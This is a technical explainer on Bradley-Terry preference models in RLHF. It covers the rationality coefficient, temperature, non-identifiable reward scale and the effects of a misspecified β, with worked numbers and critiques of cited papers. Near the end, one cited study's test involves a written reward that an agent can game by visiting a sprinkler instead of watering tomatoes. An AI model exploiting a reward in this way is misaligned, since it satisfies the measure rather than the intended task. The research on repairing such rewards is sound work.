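# Rationality, temperature and reward scale in models that learn from human comparisons

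## What do rationality, temperature and scale mean in a comparison model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's judgments of its output instead of on a hand-written objective. For language models, those judgments are mostly comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards.

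Nobody observes the reward directly, so developers have to infer it from people's picks. To do this, they need an assumption about how picks depend on rewards, usually the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929 to estimate "playing strengths", and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

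*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Answer A names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. Answer B is just "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. The participant preferred A. Suppose that A has the higher reward, and let d be the reward gap, the reward of A minus the reward of B. Another rater might still pick B because she skimmed, did not know who was president, or finds long answers tiresome. The Bradley-Terry model turns d into a probability that she picks A, which is 73% in the running example.

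### From noisy impressions to a probability

The usual derivation starts with a rater who forms a momentary impression of each answer, its utility, and picks the answer with the higher one. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, set it out in this form. The utility is the reward times a coefficient β, plus a random error ε:

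$$U(A) = \beta\, r(A) + \varepsilon_A, \qquad U(B) = \beta\, r(B) + \varepsilon_B$$

The two errors are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The chance that a Gumbel draw falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

The rater picks A when U(A) exceeds U(B), which happens when ε_B is smaller than ε_A + βd. Hold ε_A at some value x for a moment. The chance that ε_B is small enough is then exp(−exp(−x−βd)). Now average over all the values that ε_A might take, weighting each by its Gumbel density:

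$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x}\, e^{-e^{-x}}\, e^{-e^{-x-\beta d}}\, dx$$

The substitution t = exp(−x) clears most of this away:

$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{0}^{\infty} e^{-t\,(1+e^{-\beta d})}\, dt = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}} = \sigma(\beta d)$$

That is the Bradley-Terry formula. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

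The number β is the rationality coefficient. When β is zero, the rater picks at random, however large the reward gap between the answers. As β grows, her choices follow the reward more closely. Its inverse, T = 1/β, is called the temperature, a name from statistical physics, where the same exponential form describes how particles spread over energy levels. Dividing both utilities by β doesn't change which is larger, and it turns each into the reward plus T times the error. T therefore scales the rater's noise in units of reward. The errors are standard Gumbel draws, which have a standard deviation of about 1.28, so at T = 2 the noise in her judgment of each answer has a standard deviation of about 2.6 reward units.

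The "units of the reward" are arbitrary, since rewards have no natural unit like the kilogram. The reward scale is whatever unit the gaps between rewards are in. Multiplying every reward by ten makes every gap ten times larger but keeps the answers in the same order.

The odds of A are its probability divided by the probability of B, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds equal βd. When βd is 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, which corresponds to the 73% probability in the running example.

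| βd (log-odds) | Odds of A over B | Rater picks A | Rater picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 2% |

The curve flattens quickly. Increasing the gap from 0 to 2 raises the probability by 38 percentage points, but going from 2 to 4 adds only 10. Telling a large gap from a very large one therefore requires counting rare mistakes, which takes many answers.

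The 73% is the probability that one person picks A, whereas the agreement rates that RLHF projects publish measure how often two raters make the same choice. If two people independently pick A with probability 73%, they agree only about 61% of the time (both pick A, or both pick B). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites one project whose labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time and another whose researchers agreed 73% of the time. To agree 73% of the time on a pair like this one, each rater would have to pick A about 84% of the time, which puts βd near 1.65.

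Gumbel noise is used because it gives a simple closed formula for the choice probabilities, according to *Week 4*, a lecture in the econometrics course ResEcon 703. Normally distributed noise gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which has a similar S-shaped curve but no such formula.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give a better argument in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. If we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by a certain average amount, the distribution that fits this fact and assumes the least beyond it (the maximum-entropy distribution) is the Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × reward). With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model again. Each average shortfall corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. The argument justifies the formula when the average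 shortfall is all we know about how a person's choices fail, but it does not show that actual raters fail in the way the formula describes.

### Fitting a reward to the answers

The likelihood of a candidate reward function is the probability of the observed answers if that function were the true one. Suppose 100 raters compare A with B, 73 of them pick A, and β is fixed at 1. The likelihood of a candidate gap g is then σ(g)⁷³ × (1 − σ(g))²⁷. These numbers are tiny, so people use the logarithm, which is −69.3 for a gap of 0, −58.3 for a gap of 1 and −66.7 for a gap of 2.

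A maximum-likelihood fit chooses the candidate with the highest likelihood, which here is g = ln(73/27), or about 0.99. A real dataset usually has one answer per pair rather than a hundred, so the network has to share what it learns across pairs, but the fit still maximizes likelihood.

Reward-model training is this fit with the sign flipped, so that the computer minimises instead of maximising. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the statisticians' survey, derives the standard loss for one comparison:

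$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(\text{chosen}) - \hat r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

The hat marks the network's estimates. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of this loss over the dataset. The loss on a pair is 0.69 if the network gives both answers the same reward, 0.31 if it gives the chosen answer a reward 1 higher than the other's, and 0.02 if the reward is 4 higher. Confident mistakes produce a large loss. If the network gives the chosen answer a reward 4 lower than the other's, the loss is just over 4.

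This formula omits β, which is the same as setting it to 1, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out. The convention is common outside language models too. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) includes β = 1 as a baseline because other work so often assumes it. Economists who study consumer choice also fix the scale, but they state that they are doing so, while reward-model code just leaves the symbol out. Bierlaire, for example, writes "Scale must be normalized" right next to the assumption about the noise in the slides for *Logit with multiple alternatives*.

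When β is set to 1, a reward model's outputs are in units of log-odds. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, states that the difference between two rewards represents the log-odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other. Choices alone are not enough to separate β from the true reward gap. A rater with β = 2 and a true gap of 0.5 picks A 73% of the time, as does a rater with β = 1 and a true gap of 1, so the fitted gap is 1 in both cases.

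The zero point of the reward is also arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the gaps between them. Ouyang and colleagues used that freedom to shift their reward model so that answers written by their labelers scored zero on average.

A reward posterior gives a weight to every candidate reward function, whereas maximum likelihood returns only the one that fits best. The calculation starts from a prior, which is the set of weights before any answers come in. It multiplies each weight by the likelihood of the answers under that reward function, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. For example, with β at 1 and equal prior weights on gaps of 0, 1 and 2, if seven of ten raters pick A, the posterior puts about 56% on a gap of 1, 25% on a gap of 0 and 18% on a gap of 2. If 73 of a hundred raters pick A, it puts more than 99.9% on a gap of 1. Both calculations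 assume that β is known. With the wrong β, the posterior would still concentrate on one gap as more answers came in, but it would be the wrong gap.

### One letter for two coefficients

In many papers, β also stands for the weight on a penalty used in training the language model. Once developers have a reward model, they usually train the language model to raise the reward minus this penalty, which grows as the model drifts from its starting point. They measure the drift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the answer probabilities of the trained model with those of the starting model. *β-DPO (2024)* explicitly defines β as this weight.

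The clash is worst in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) writes the Bradley-Terry formula with no rationality coefficient. It then expresses the reward of an answer, up to a term that cancels in comparisons, as the KL weight times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. Substituting this reward into Bradley-Terry gives a logistic function of a difference multiplied by the KL weight, which appears where a rater's rationality coefficient would go. But the KL weight expresses how tightly the developers hold the model to its starting point. The rater's β is 1 in this formula, so it isn't written.

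The survey by Liu, Shi and Sun has both uses in one document, the KL weight in the pages on DPO and the reliability of an annotator a few pages later. To keep them apart, β from here on is always the rater's rationality coefficient, and λ is the KL coefficient, whatever letter the original authors chose. (Liu, Lu and Sun use σ for rationality, which is the logistic function almost everywhere else.)

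### What "rational" stands for

In a comparison model, "rationality" refers to the slope, β. Researchers use the word for at least three things about a rater: how much attention she pays, how skilled she is, and how far she agrees with the reward that the developers are trying to learn. Inattention, lack of skill or disagreement can each lower β.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) interprets β in terms of attention, using the economic theory of rational inattention. In that theory, a rater weighs the benefit of picking correctly against the cost of taking in information. At the best trade-off, her log-odds are the payoff gap divided by the information cost, plus a default lean set by her expectations before she looks closely. So β is the inverse of the information cost, and it can differ from one comparison to the next. Xing calls the resulting model of labels a simplification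 motivated by the theory, not a consequence of it.

This view lets us distinguish comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. The South African example can easily be the second kind. The gap between a correct name and an outdated one is large, but seeing it takes a fact the rater may not know, and a rater who doesn't spend a minute looking it up may well pick each answer about half the time. A standard reward model fitted to those choices will give the right president and the wrong one nearly equal scores.

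In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal and colleagues (2022) treat rationality as a skill, using β to represent how good an optimiser the person is. Liu, Lu and Sun likewise speak of a rater's "rationality or expertise", and they let the coefficient go below zero for someone who tends to prefer the worse answer. More time or better pay might raise a distracted rater's β, but neither will do much for someone judging a proof she cannot follow.

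Skill in this sense covers random slips, but it fits poorly with mistakes that most people make in the same direction. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses the Linda problem as an example. People read a description of a politically engaged woman and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which cannot be more probable than the first. With β at zero or above, Bradley-Terry predicts that people pick the better answer at least half the time, so noise alone cannot produce a majority for the wrong answer. That majority would require a negative β or a reward function that favours the mistake.

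Agreement with a common reward is the least obvious sense, because the formula's notation obscures it. When developers pool the answers of many raters, they use one reward function r for everybody and, at most, a separate β for each person. Liu, Shi and Sun say that an annotator with a larger β makes choices that follow the latent reward ordering more closely, and they list values, along with expertise and attention, among the ways annotators differ. Suppose a rater wants the shortest answer that is not absurd. She reads every pair carefully, would give the same verdict again next week, and often picks the curt reply that the others reject. Her β is high when measured against her own preferences, but it may be close to zero, or negative, when measured against the pooled reward.

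## Why can choices not separate reward scale from rationality?

The Bradley-Terry formula contains the rationality coefficient β and the reward gap only as a product, so a change that preserves the product preserves every prediction. Take any positive number k, multiply all the rewards by k and divide β by k. For any two answers A and B,

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{k}\,\big(k\,r(A)-k\,r(B)\big)\right)=\sigma\big(\beta\,(r(A)-r(B))\big)$$

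The k cancels for every pair a rater could compare. The likelihood of a dataset is a product of these probabilities, so (r, β) and (kr, β/k) fit every possible dataset equally well, however large it is. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Neither β nor the scale of the rewards is identifiable from choices alone.

The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the differences between rewards unchanged. Fang and colleagues point out that a single constraint, such as making the rewards sum to zero, fixes this constant only if a chain of comparisons links every item to every other. In language-model data, raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, so no chain links different prompts, and each prompt has its own arbitrary constant. If a reward model gives 3 to a poem and 1 to an answer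 about tax, the raters' choices are not evidence that the poem is better.

### Two raters who give the same answers

Suppose Ana has β = 1, and her reward gaps for two pairs are 1 and 2. Ben has β = 0.5, and his gaps for the same pairs are 2 and 4.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| β | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reward gaps | 1 and 2 | 2 and 4 |
| Log-odds | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Picks the better answer | 73% and 88% | 73% and 88% |

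If Ben cares twice as much as Ana and follows his preferences half as reliably, no comparison can show which of them filled in a given questionnaire. The difference between them is real only if the reward has to predict something besides these choices, such as how much each would pay for the better answer or how long each takes to decide.

With one positive β for all the data, choices identify the ordering of the answers, since raters pick the better one more than half the time. They also identify the log-odds of each comparison. Dividing one log-odds by another cancels β, so the ratios of reward gaps are identifiable too. In the example, Ana and Ben both have a ratio of 2. If several raters share a reward function, the ratio of one rater's β to another's is also identifiable, though neither β is on its own. Flipping the signs of β and every reward doesn't change their product, so a model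 that allows a negative β needs a further assumption to tell the best answer from the worst.

All of this assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of A over C must equal those of A over B plus those of B over C. Xing shows that when inattention breaks this rule, the fit still converges. When the log-odds are small, it converges to a weighted least-squares compromise between them, with each pair weighted by how often it appeared. Showing raters a different mix of pairs would therefore change the fitted reward gaps even if nobody's judgment had changed. Xing also gives a case in which the fitted reward ranks B above A although A is the better answer on careful reflection.

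### Ratios of gaps rest on the noise distribution

Ratios of reward gaps have no unit, but they depend on the shape of the curve that turns gaps into probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this curve is the logistic function, because the difference between the errors on the two answers has a logistic distribution. The Thurstone-Mosteller model uses the cumulative normal curve instead, because it treats that difference as normally distributed.

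For each of four given pick rates, the table shows the gap that would produce it under each of the two curves, with the noise in its standard form.

| Raters pick the better answer | Gap, logistic noise | Ratio to the first gap | Gap, normal noise | Ratio to the first gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 88.1% | 2 | 2 | 1.18 | 1.91 |
| 98.2% | 4 | 4 | 2.10 | 3.40 |
| 99.75% | 6 | 6 | 2.81 | 4.56 |

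The two curves nearly agree for moderate preferences but differ for strong ones. The normal distribution has thinner tails, so the chance of a rare mistake falls faster as the reward gap grows, and a smaller gap can explain a pick rate of 99.75%.

The assumed noise distribution can change a decision. Suppose raters prefer B to C 73.1% of the time and A to C 98.2% of the time, and the choice is between B for certain and a gamble with a 27% chance of A and a 73% chance of C. If C has a reward of 0 and B has a reward of 1, then under logistic noise A has a reward of 4, and the gamble is better than B because its expected reward is 1.08. Under normal noise A has a reward of 3.40, so the gamble's expected reward is 0.92 and B is better.

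Data could in principle settle which curve is right, since raters should choose A over B 95.3% of the time under logistic noise and 93.1% under normal noise. But by a rough calculation, detecting that difference would take about two thousand comparisons of each of the three pairs, and Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that in reward modelling raters typically compare each answer only once. In practice, developers assume the logistic curve without testing it. Sun and colleagues argue that this needn't matter, because any increasing transformation of the true reward still puts the answers in the right order. The right order is enough for picking the best of several answers, but not for the gamble.

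Asking people about the gamble directly would avoid the problem. Suppose a rater maximises expected reward, apart from noise in her choices. If she picks the gamble over B half the time when the chance of A is 25%, then A is four times as far above C as B is. Under any symmetric noise curve, a pick rate of 50% means a gap of zero, so this result doesn't depend on which of those curves describes her. The method still can't measure how large any of the gaps is.

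### Conventions for the unit

The data don't fix the unit of reward, so the modeller has to choose one. For example, if the log-odds are 1 for answer B over C and 2 for answer A over C, and the reward of C is set to zero, four common conventions describe the data as follows.

| Convention | Rewards of C, B and A | β |
|---|---|---|
| β equals 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 |
| Lowest reward 0, highest reward 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 2 |
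| Squares of the rewards sum to 1 | 0, 0.45, 0.89 | 2.24 |
| Rewards sum to 1 | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 3 |

Across the rows, β ranges from 1 to 3 for the same rater making the same choices, because each row uses a different convention. Choosing a convention sets the unit of reward and doesn't measure anything about the rater. Some of these conventions also rest on further assumptions, which can be wrong.

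Setting β to 1 defines one unit of reward as the gap between two answers at which a rater picks the better one 73% of the time. If all raters share one β, this choice is harmless because it only sets the scale of the rewards. If raters differ in reliability, training code that still gives each of them a β of 1 treats them all as equally reliable.

Another convention fixes the norm, or length, of a vector of reward weights. One example is from inverse game theory, which tries to infer players' payoffs from how they play. Earlier methods for players who choose noisily assumed that the temperature was known, but *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) does not. It studies two-player games in which each player chooses better actions more often, but not always, and an unknown temperature τ sets the noise. The payoffs are sums of known features, weighted by a vector θ. For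 any k > 0, (kθ, kτ) explains the same play as (θ, τ), so a careful player in a low-stakes game behaves exactly like a careless one in a high-stakes game.

Their solution is to assume that the length of θ is some known number. They first estimate θ/τ by least squares, then use the assumed length to split it into its two parts. Virk and colleagues prove that the errors in both parts shrink in proportion to 1/√N as the number of observations N grows, and they describe this as recovering rewards and rationality jointly. But the temperature comes out right only if the assumed length is right, and the data don't supply the length. They show this themselves:

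$$\hat\tau \approx \tau \times \frac{\text{assumed length}}{\text{true length}}$$

In one simulation, the true length of θ is 5 and the true temperature is 2. Anyone who assumed a length of 1 would estimate a temperature of 0.4, and more data would only make them more confident in that estimate. The direction of θ, which gives the relative importance of the features, can still be estimated well. Its error stayed low when the assumed length ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it.

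Weights that are non-negative and sum to one suit cases where the weights are also used for something other than modelling choices. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, build a personalised language model by averaging the parameters of several specialist models, each trained on a different reward, such as one measure of summary quality. They infer the weights w that a user puts on each reward from the user's choices, then use the same weights for the averaging, which is why the weights should sum to one. They model choices using Bradley-Terry with log-odds w·d/τ, where d lists the differences between the two outputs on each reward and τ is again a temperature.

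Only the vector v = w/τ affects the choices. (They call this vector β, but it isn't the rationality coefficient.) Because the weights sum to one, the entries of v sum to 1/τ, which gives

$$\tau=\frac{1}{\sum_i v_i},\qquad w=\frac{v}{\sum_i v_i}$$

For instance, if we estimate from the choices that v = (1.5, 0.5) and require the weights to sum to one, then τ is 0.5 and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If we required the weights to sum to ten instead, the same choices would give a τ of 5 and weights of 7.5 and 2.5.

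One constraint is enough to set the unit, and any further constraint restricts which choices the model can explain. Requiring non-negative weights rules out a user who wants less of something that one of the rewards measures. Fixing both the sum of the weights and τ, with τ at 1, would also rule out some users. Because Shen and colleagues rescale the reward differences so that none exceeds 1 in size, the model could then only predict pick rates from 27% to 73%. It could not fit a user who picks the same kind of answer nine times out of ten.

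Economists who study risk often fix the utility function at two outcomes. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, infer how much a person values amounts of money from choices between lotteries. They set the utility of a zero outcome to 0 and that of the largest outcome to 1, then estimate the curve in between and the temperature T, which is the scale of the Gumbel noise. A T of 0.1 then means that the noise scale is a tenth of the difference in utility between the worst and best outcomes. They state in a footnote that choices do not identify the utility function and the noise scale separately. They still keep them as separate parameters, partly because other kinds of data, such as ratings, may not allow the modeller to absorb one into the other.

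The anchors cause trouble when we compare people. If a student and a millionaire choose between lotteries with a top prize of £1,000, and the millionaire barely cares which lottery she gets, she will choose almost at random. Because the convention assigns both people a utility of 1 for the £1,000, her small stakes have to be represented as a high temperature. We can't tell from her choices whether she is careless or just rich.

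A prior on the size of rewards gives a probability for each reward scale, but choices cannot distinguish between scales that fit the data equally well. Suppose a modeller thinks a certain gap is 1 with probability 80% and 2 with probability 20%, and thinks β is equally likely to be 1 or 0.5. If the data show log-odds of 1, either the gap is 1 and β = 1, or the gap is 2 and β = 0.5. The posterior probability of a gap of 1 is 80%, and it is still 80% after a million more answers. The data rule out other products of gap and β, but the 80/20 split between the two remaining possibilities comes from the prior.

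The zero point also needs a convention, and the choice affects how uncertain the estimated scores look. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, compare fixing one item's score at zero with making all the scores sum to zero. Both give the same choice probabilities, but the standard errors differ. They recommend making the scores sum to zero because a poorly chosen reference item adds uncertainty to all the other scores.

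### When the model orders every pair correctly

With β set to 1, the gaps between fitted rewards should be log-odds, and the data should determine their size. The data cannot do so when the model is flexible enough to put every training pair in the right order. The loss on a correctly ordered pair is 0.313 for a gap of 1 and 0.0067 for a gap of 5. Multiplying all the rewards by any number above 1 therefore lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite set of rewards is best.

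Mistakes in ordering the training pairs limit the reward scale. Suppose a model puts the same reward gap between the two options in every training pair and orders nine pairs out of ten correctly. The loss on a wrongly ordered pair grows roughly linearly with the gap, and the total loss is lowest when the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2, which corresponds to a pick rate of 90%. If the model orders 99 pairs out of 100 correctly, the best gap is about 4.6, and if it makes no mistakes, the best gap is infinite.

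Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Beyond Binary Preferences* for models of graded answers such as "slightly better". These models also have to learn the boundaries between the grades. If every training example falls within the right boundaries, scaling up the rewards and the boundaries together always lowers the loss. When they trained without a penalty on the boundaries, the boundaries kept growing, as the theorem predicts.

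Lester Ford showed in 1957 that, for a fixed list of items with one score each, a finite best fit exists and is unique up to a constant if and only if every way of splitting the items into two groups leaves some item in each group that has beaten an item in the other. An item that has won all its comparisons breaks this condition, and its fitted score grows without limit. Reward-model data break the condition almost everywhere. With N answers and N/2 comparisons, which Sun and colleagues describe as typical, each answer appears once, so every chosen answer has won its only comparison. If each answer had its own free score, the gap in every comparison would be infinite. A finite scale therefore has to come from the network, which uses the same parameters for all answers and may be unable to fit every rater's choices at once, though a large network trained for long enough often can.

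The reward gap stays finite in any real training run, and its growth slows as it widens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains why: each pair's effect on the parameters is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice. The paper treats this as a useful way to concentrate on hard examples. It also means that the effect falls from 0.27 at a gap of 1 to 0.0067 at a gap of 5. In the simplest case, where training adjusts the gap directly in small steps, the gap eventually grows with the logarithm of training time. Training ten times longer then adds about 2.3 to the gap, so the final reward scale depends on when training stopped.

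Regularisation, a penalty on large values that developers add to the loss, also sets the scale. For one pair with one label, if the penalty is 0.05 times the squared gap, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.6. With the same single label, the best gap is 3.4 if the penalty is a tenth as strong and 5.2 if it is a hundredth as strong.

Recent methods routinely include such penalties. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains coding agents by comparing several attempts at a task and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results, with a penalty on the squared scores. If one attempt wins all its comparisons, the penalty alone determines how far its score is above the others. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) notes that Bradley-Terry reward models push their predicted probabilities towards 1, and proves that a Bayesian training objective has a finite optimum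 instead. The proof requires a positive weight on the penalty that keeps the model close to its prior. Both methods give a finite scale, but neither learns the size of the gaps between scores from the raters.

A drifting reward scale makes it hard to compare reward models by the size of their reward gaps. Afsharrad and colleagues report that a standard Bradley-Terry model made 433 errors on a test set, favoring the wrong response by 3.83 on average and by as much as 20. Their own model made 282 errors, with a mean gap of 0.50 and none above 2.5. They present the smaller gaps as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors. Rescaling rewards doesn't change the number of errors, so that drop is real. But dividing all the Bradley-Terry model's rewards by eight would reduce its mean gap on errors to 0.48 and its largest to about 2.5, and the model would still make the same 433 errors.

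## What happens to the inferred reward when the assumed temperature is wrong?

The harm from a wrong β depends on whether the fit can rescale the rewards to compensate. Maximum likelihood with no limit on reward size can compensate completely. Choices determine only the product of β and the reward gap, so doubling the assumed β halves the inferred gaps but leaves the predictions and the ordering unchanged. Virk and colleagues describe the same effect in games, where a wrong temperature biases the scale of the inferred payoffs. The altered scale can still cause problems later, when developers weigh the reward against the KL penalty.

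Rescaling the inferred rewards can correct for a wrong β only if β is wrong by the same factor in every comparison. Suppose two pairs both have a true reward gap of 1, but a rater with β = 2 judged one pair and a rater with β = 0.5 judged the other. A fit that assumes β = 1 for both gives gaps of 2 and 0.5. One gap then looks four times as large as the other, and rescaling doesn't change that ratio.

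A penalty on large rewards also limits how far the fit can rescale rewards to compensate for a wrong temperature. Take one pair with one label and a penalty of 0.05 times the squared gap between the two rewards. The fitted model predicts that raters will pick the chosen answer 69% of the time if the modeller assumes β = 0.5, 84% if she assumes β = 1, and 93% if she assumes β = 2. With a low β, only a large gap could produce a confident prediction, and the penalty discourages large gaps. This penalised fit picks the most probable gap given the label and a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, so it is already partly Bayesian.

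### Rewards of known size

Suppose that either A is better than B by exactly 1 or B is better than A by exactly 1, with equal prior probability, and that raters pick A 7 times in 10. Each pick of A multiplies the odds that A is better by σ(β)/σ(−β), which equals exp(β), and each pick of B divides them by the same amount. The posterior odds are therefore

$$\frac{e^{7\beta}}{e^{3\beta}} = e^{4\beta}$$

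| Assumed β | Odds that A is better | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |
| 1 | 55 to 1 | 98.2% |
| 3 | 163,000 to 1 | over 99.999% |

The reward gap is fixed in this case, so assuming the wrong β distorts only the modeller's confidence about which answer is better. If the raters' true β is 0.2, 31% of 7–3 splits favour the worse answer. After every 7–3 split, a modeller who assumes β = 3 will be almost certain that the majority chose the better answer, including in the 31% of cases where it didn't.

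The 7–3 split suggests that the assumed β may be wrong. Raters with β = 3 would pick the better answer 95% of the time and would split 7–3 in its favour in only about one of every 110 sets of ten. But the calculation treats β as known under both hypotheses, so it compares how well they explain the split without detecting that both explain it badly.

A wrong β can't change which answer looks better in this example, but it can when the candidate gaps differ in size. If "the answers are equally good" replaces "B is better by 1", the same ten picks put the probability that A is better at 59% for β = 0.2, 69% for β = 1 and 7% for β = 3. A rater with β = 3 would rarely pick B three times in ten if A were better by 1, so assuming too much rationality makes the rater's noise count as evidence that the answers are equally good, which gets the remaining 93%.

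### Simulations with a known β

Ghosal and colleagues used simulations to measure how much a wrong β harms the inferred reward in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Their test world was a grid of 100 tiles in four colours, and a reward function was a list of four numbers, one per colour. They allowed 1,000 candidate lists, all vectors of equal magnitude, so the learning program couldn't compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards. A simulated person gave five comparisons between two paths, five demonstrations (paths that the person steers), or five emergency stops, which halt a robot partway along its planned path.

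The researchers compared three versions of the program. The default version assumed β = 1, the oracle version used the true β, and the fitted version used an estimate from a calibration round in which the simulated person pursued a known reward. Each version then planned a route using the average reward under its posterior. The researchers scored each plan by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan no better than random movement.

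When the true β was well below 1, the default version had much higher regret than the fitted one, which nearly matched the oracle. When the true β was above 1, so that the default was an underestimate, all three did about equally well. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that anyone who can't estimate β accurately should err on the low side.

That asymmetry depends partly on the measure. When they scored the inferred numbers themselves by squared error, the default version did worse under underestimation too. They point out that adding a constant to a reward function can change every number while leaving the best behaviour unchanged. Shrinkage may also contribute, because a low assumed β spreads the posterior over more vectors of length 1, and the average of different vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1 (two at right angles average to a length of 0.71). A shorter average that points in the right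 direction has a large squared error but leads to the same plan.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar asymmetry with another Bayesian method. They simulated experts at four values of β, from random to optimal, and inferred rewards under every combination of true and assumed β. They repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. They measured how much less probability the learned policy gave to the truly best action than the expert did. Slightly underestimating β gave better results than overestimating it. With only one demonstration, underestimating β even gave better results than using the true value. An exact Bayesian calculation with a correct prior should do best on average with the true β, so this advantage probably comes from the method's approximations or the choice of measure. Because the experiment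 used demonstrations, it is only indirect evidence about comparisons.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used comparisons to learn a correction to a reward function written by a person. In their test, an agent should water tomatoes, but the written reward wrongly counts dry tomatoes as watered if the agent visits a sprinkler. They simulated the labels at temperatures of 1, 1.1 and 2, but assumed a temperature of 1 in every fit. Performance didn't change at 1.1 and declined at 2.

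The result at 1.1 is weak evidence of robustness, because such a small change barely alters the labels. Raters who judge a pair correctly 90% of the time at a temperature of 1 still do so 88% of the time at 1.1, compared with 75% at 2. The decline at 2 is also hard to interpret, because noisier labels carry less information even for a fit that assumes the right temperature, and the test had no such fit for comparison, whereas Ghosal and colleagues could compare against their oracle. Some of the decline may well come from the mismatch. To match the noisier labels, the fit would have to halve all the rewards. Because the written reward has fixed units, the correction would have to cancel half of it, and the method penalises large corrections.

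### Does a higher β always mean more confidence?

Ghosal and colleagues support their advice with three propositions about how the assumed β affects what a learner infers from a person's choice. As stated, only one of them holds for comparisons.

If a rater picks the worse of two answers, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially towards zero as the assumed β grows. When the true rewards differ by 1, the probability of this mistake is 27% at β = 1, 4.7% at β = 3 and 0.005% at β = 10. A modeller who assumes β = 10 therefore treats a single mistake as very strong evidence against the true reward. With more than two options, an upper bound on the likelihood still falls as β grows, but the likelihood itself can rise at first. If the rewards are 10, 9 and 0 and the person picks the 9, the probability of that choice rises from 33% at β = 0 to a peak of about 42% near β = 0.22.

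In another proposition, Ghosal and colleagues state that the learner becomes more confident as β increases. They measure confidence by the entropy of the posterior, which is low when the posterior concentrates on a few rewards. But their proof covers only β = 0 and the limit as β grows without bound, and confidence can rise and fall in between.

Suppose a rater picks A once, and the two candidate rewards both favour A, one by 1 and the other by 10. At β = 0 her pick is random under both, so the posterior stays at 50/50. At β = 0.3 the probability of A is 57% under the smaller gap and 95% under the larger, so the posterior moves to about 38/62. At β = 3 A is very likely under both, so the posterior is 49/51. Raising β from 0.3 to 3 therefore makes the learner less confident. But in the earlier example, where the candidates favour different answers by the same amount, confidence rises steadily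 with β.

Their remaining proposition is meant to show that a low β is harmless with a perfect rater. It states that if the rater never makes a mistake, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate at any assumed β. The gaps of 1 and 10 are a counterexample to this as well. If the true gap is 1 and the rater always picks A, a gap of 10 makes her picks more probable at every positive β, so 10 fits better than the true gap. The proof fails because it maximises exp(β × reward of the chosen option) without dividing by the sum over all the options, which is needed to get a probability.

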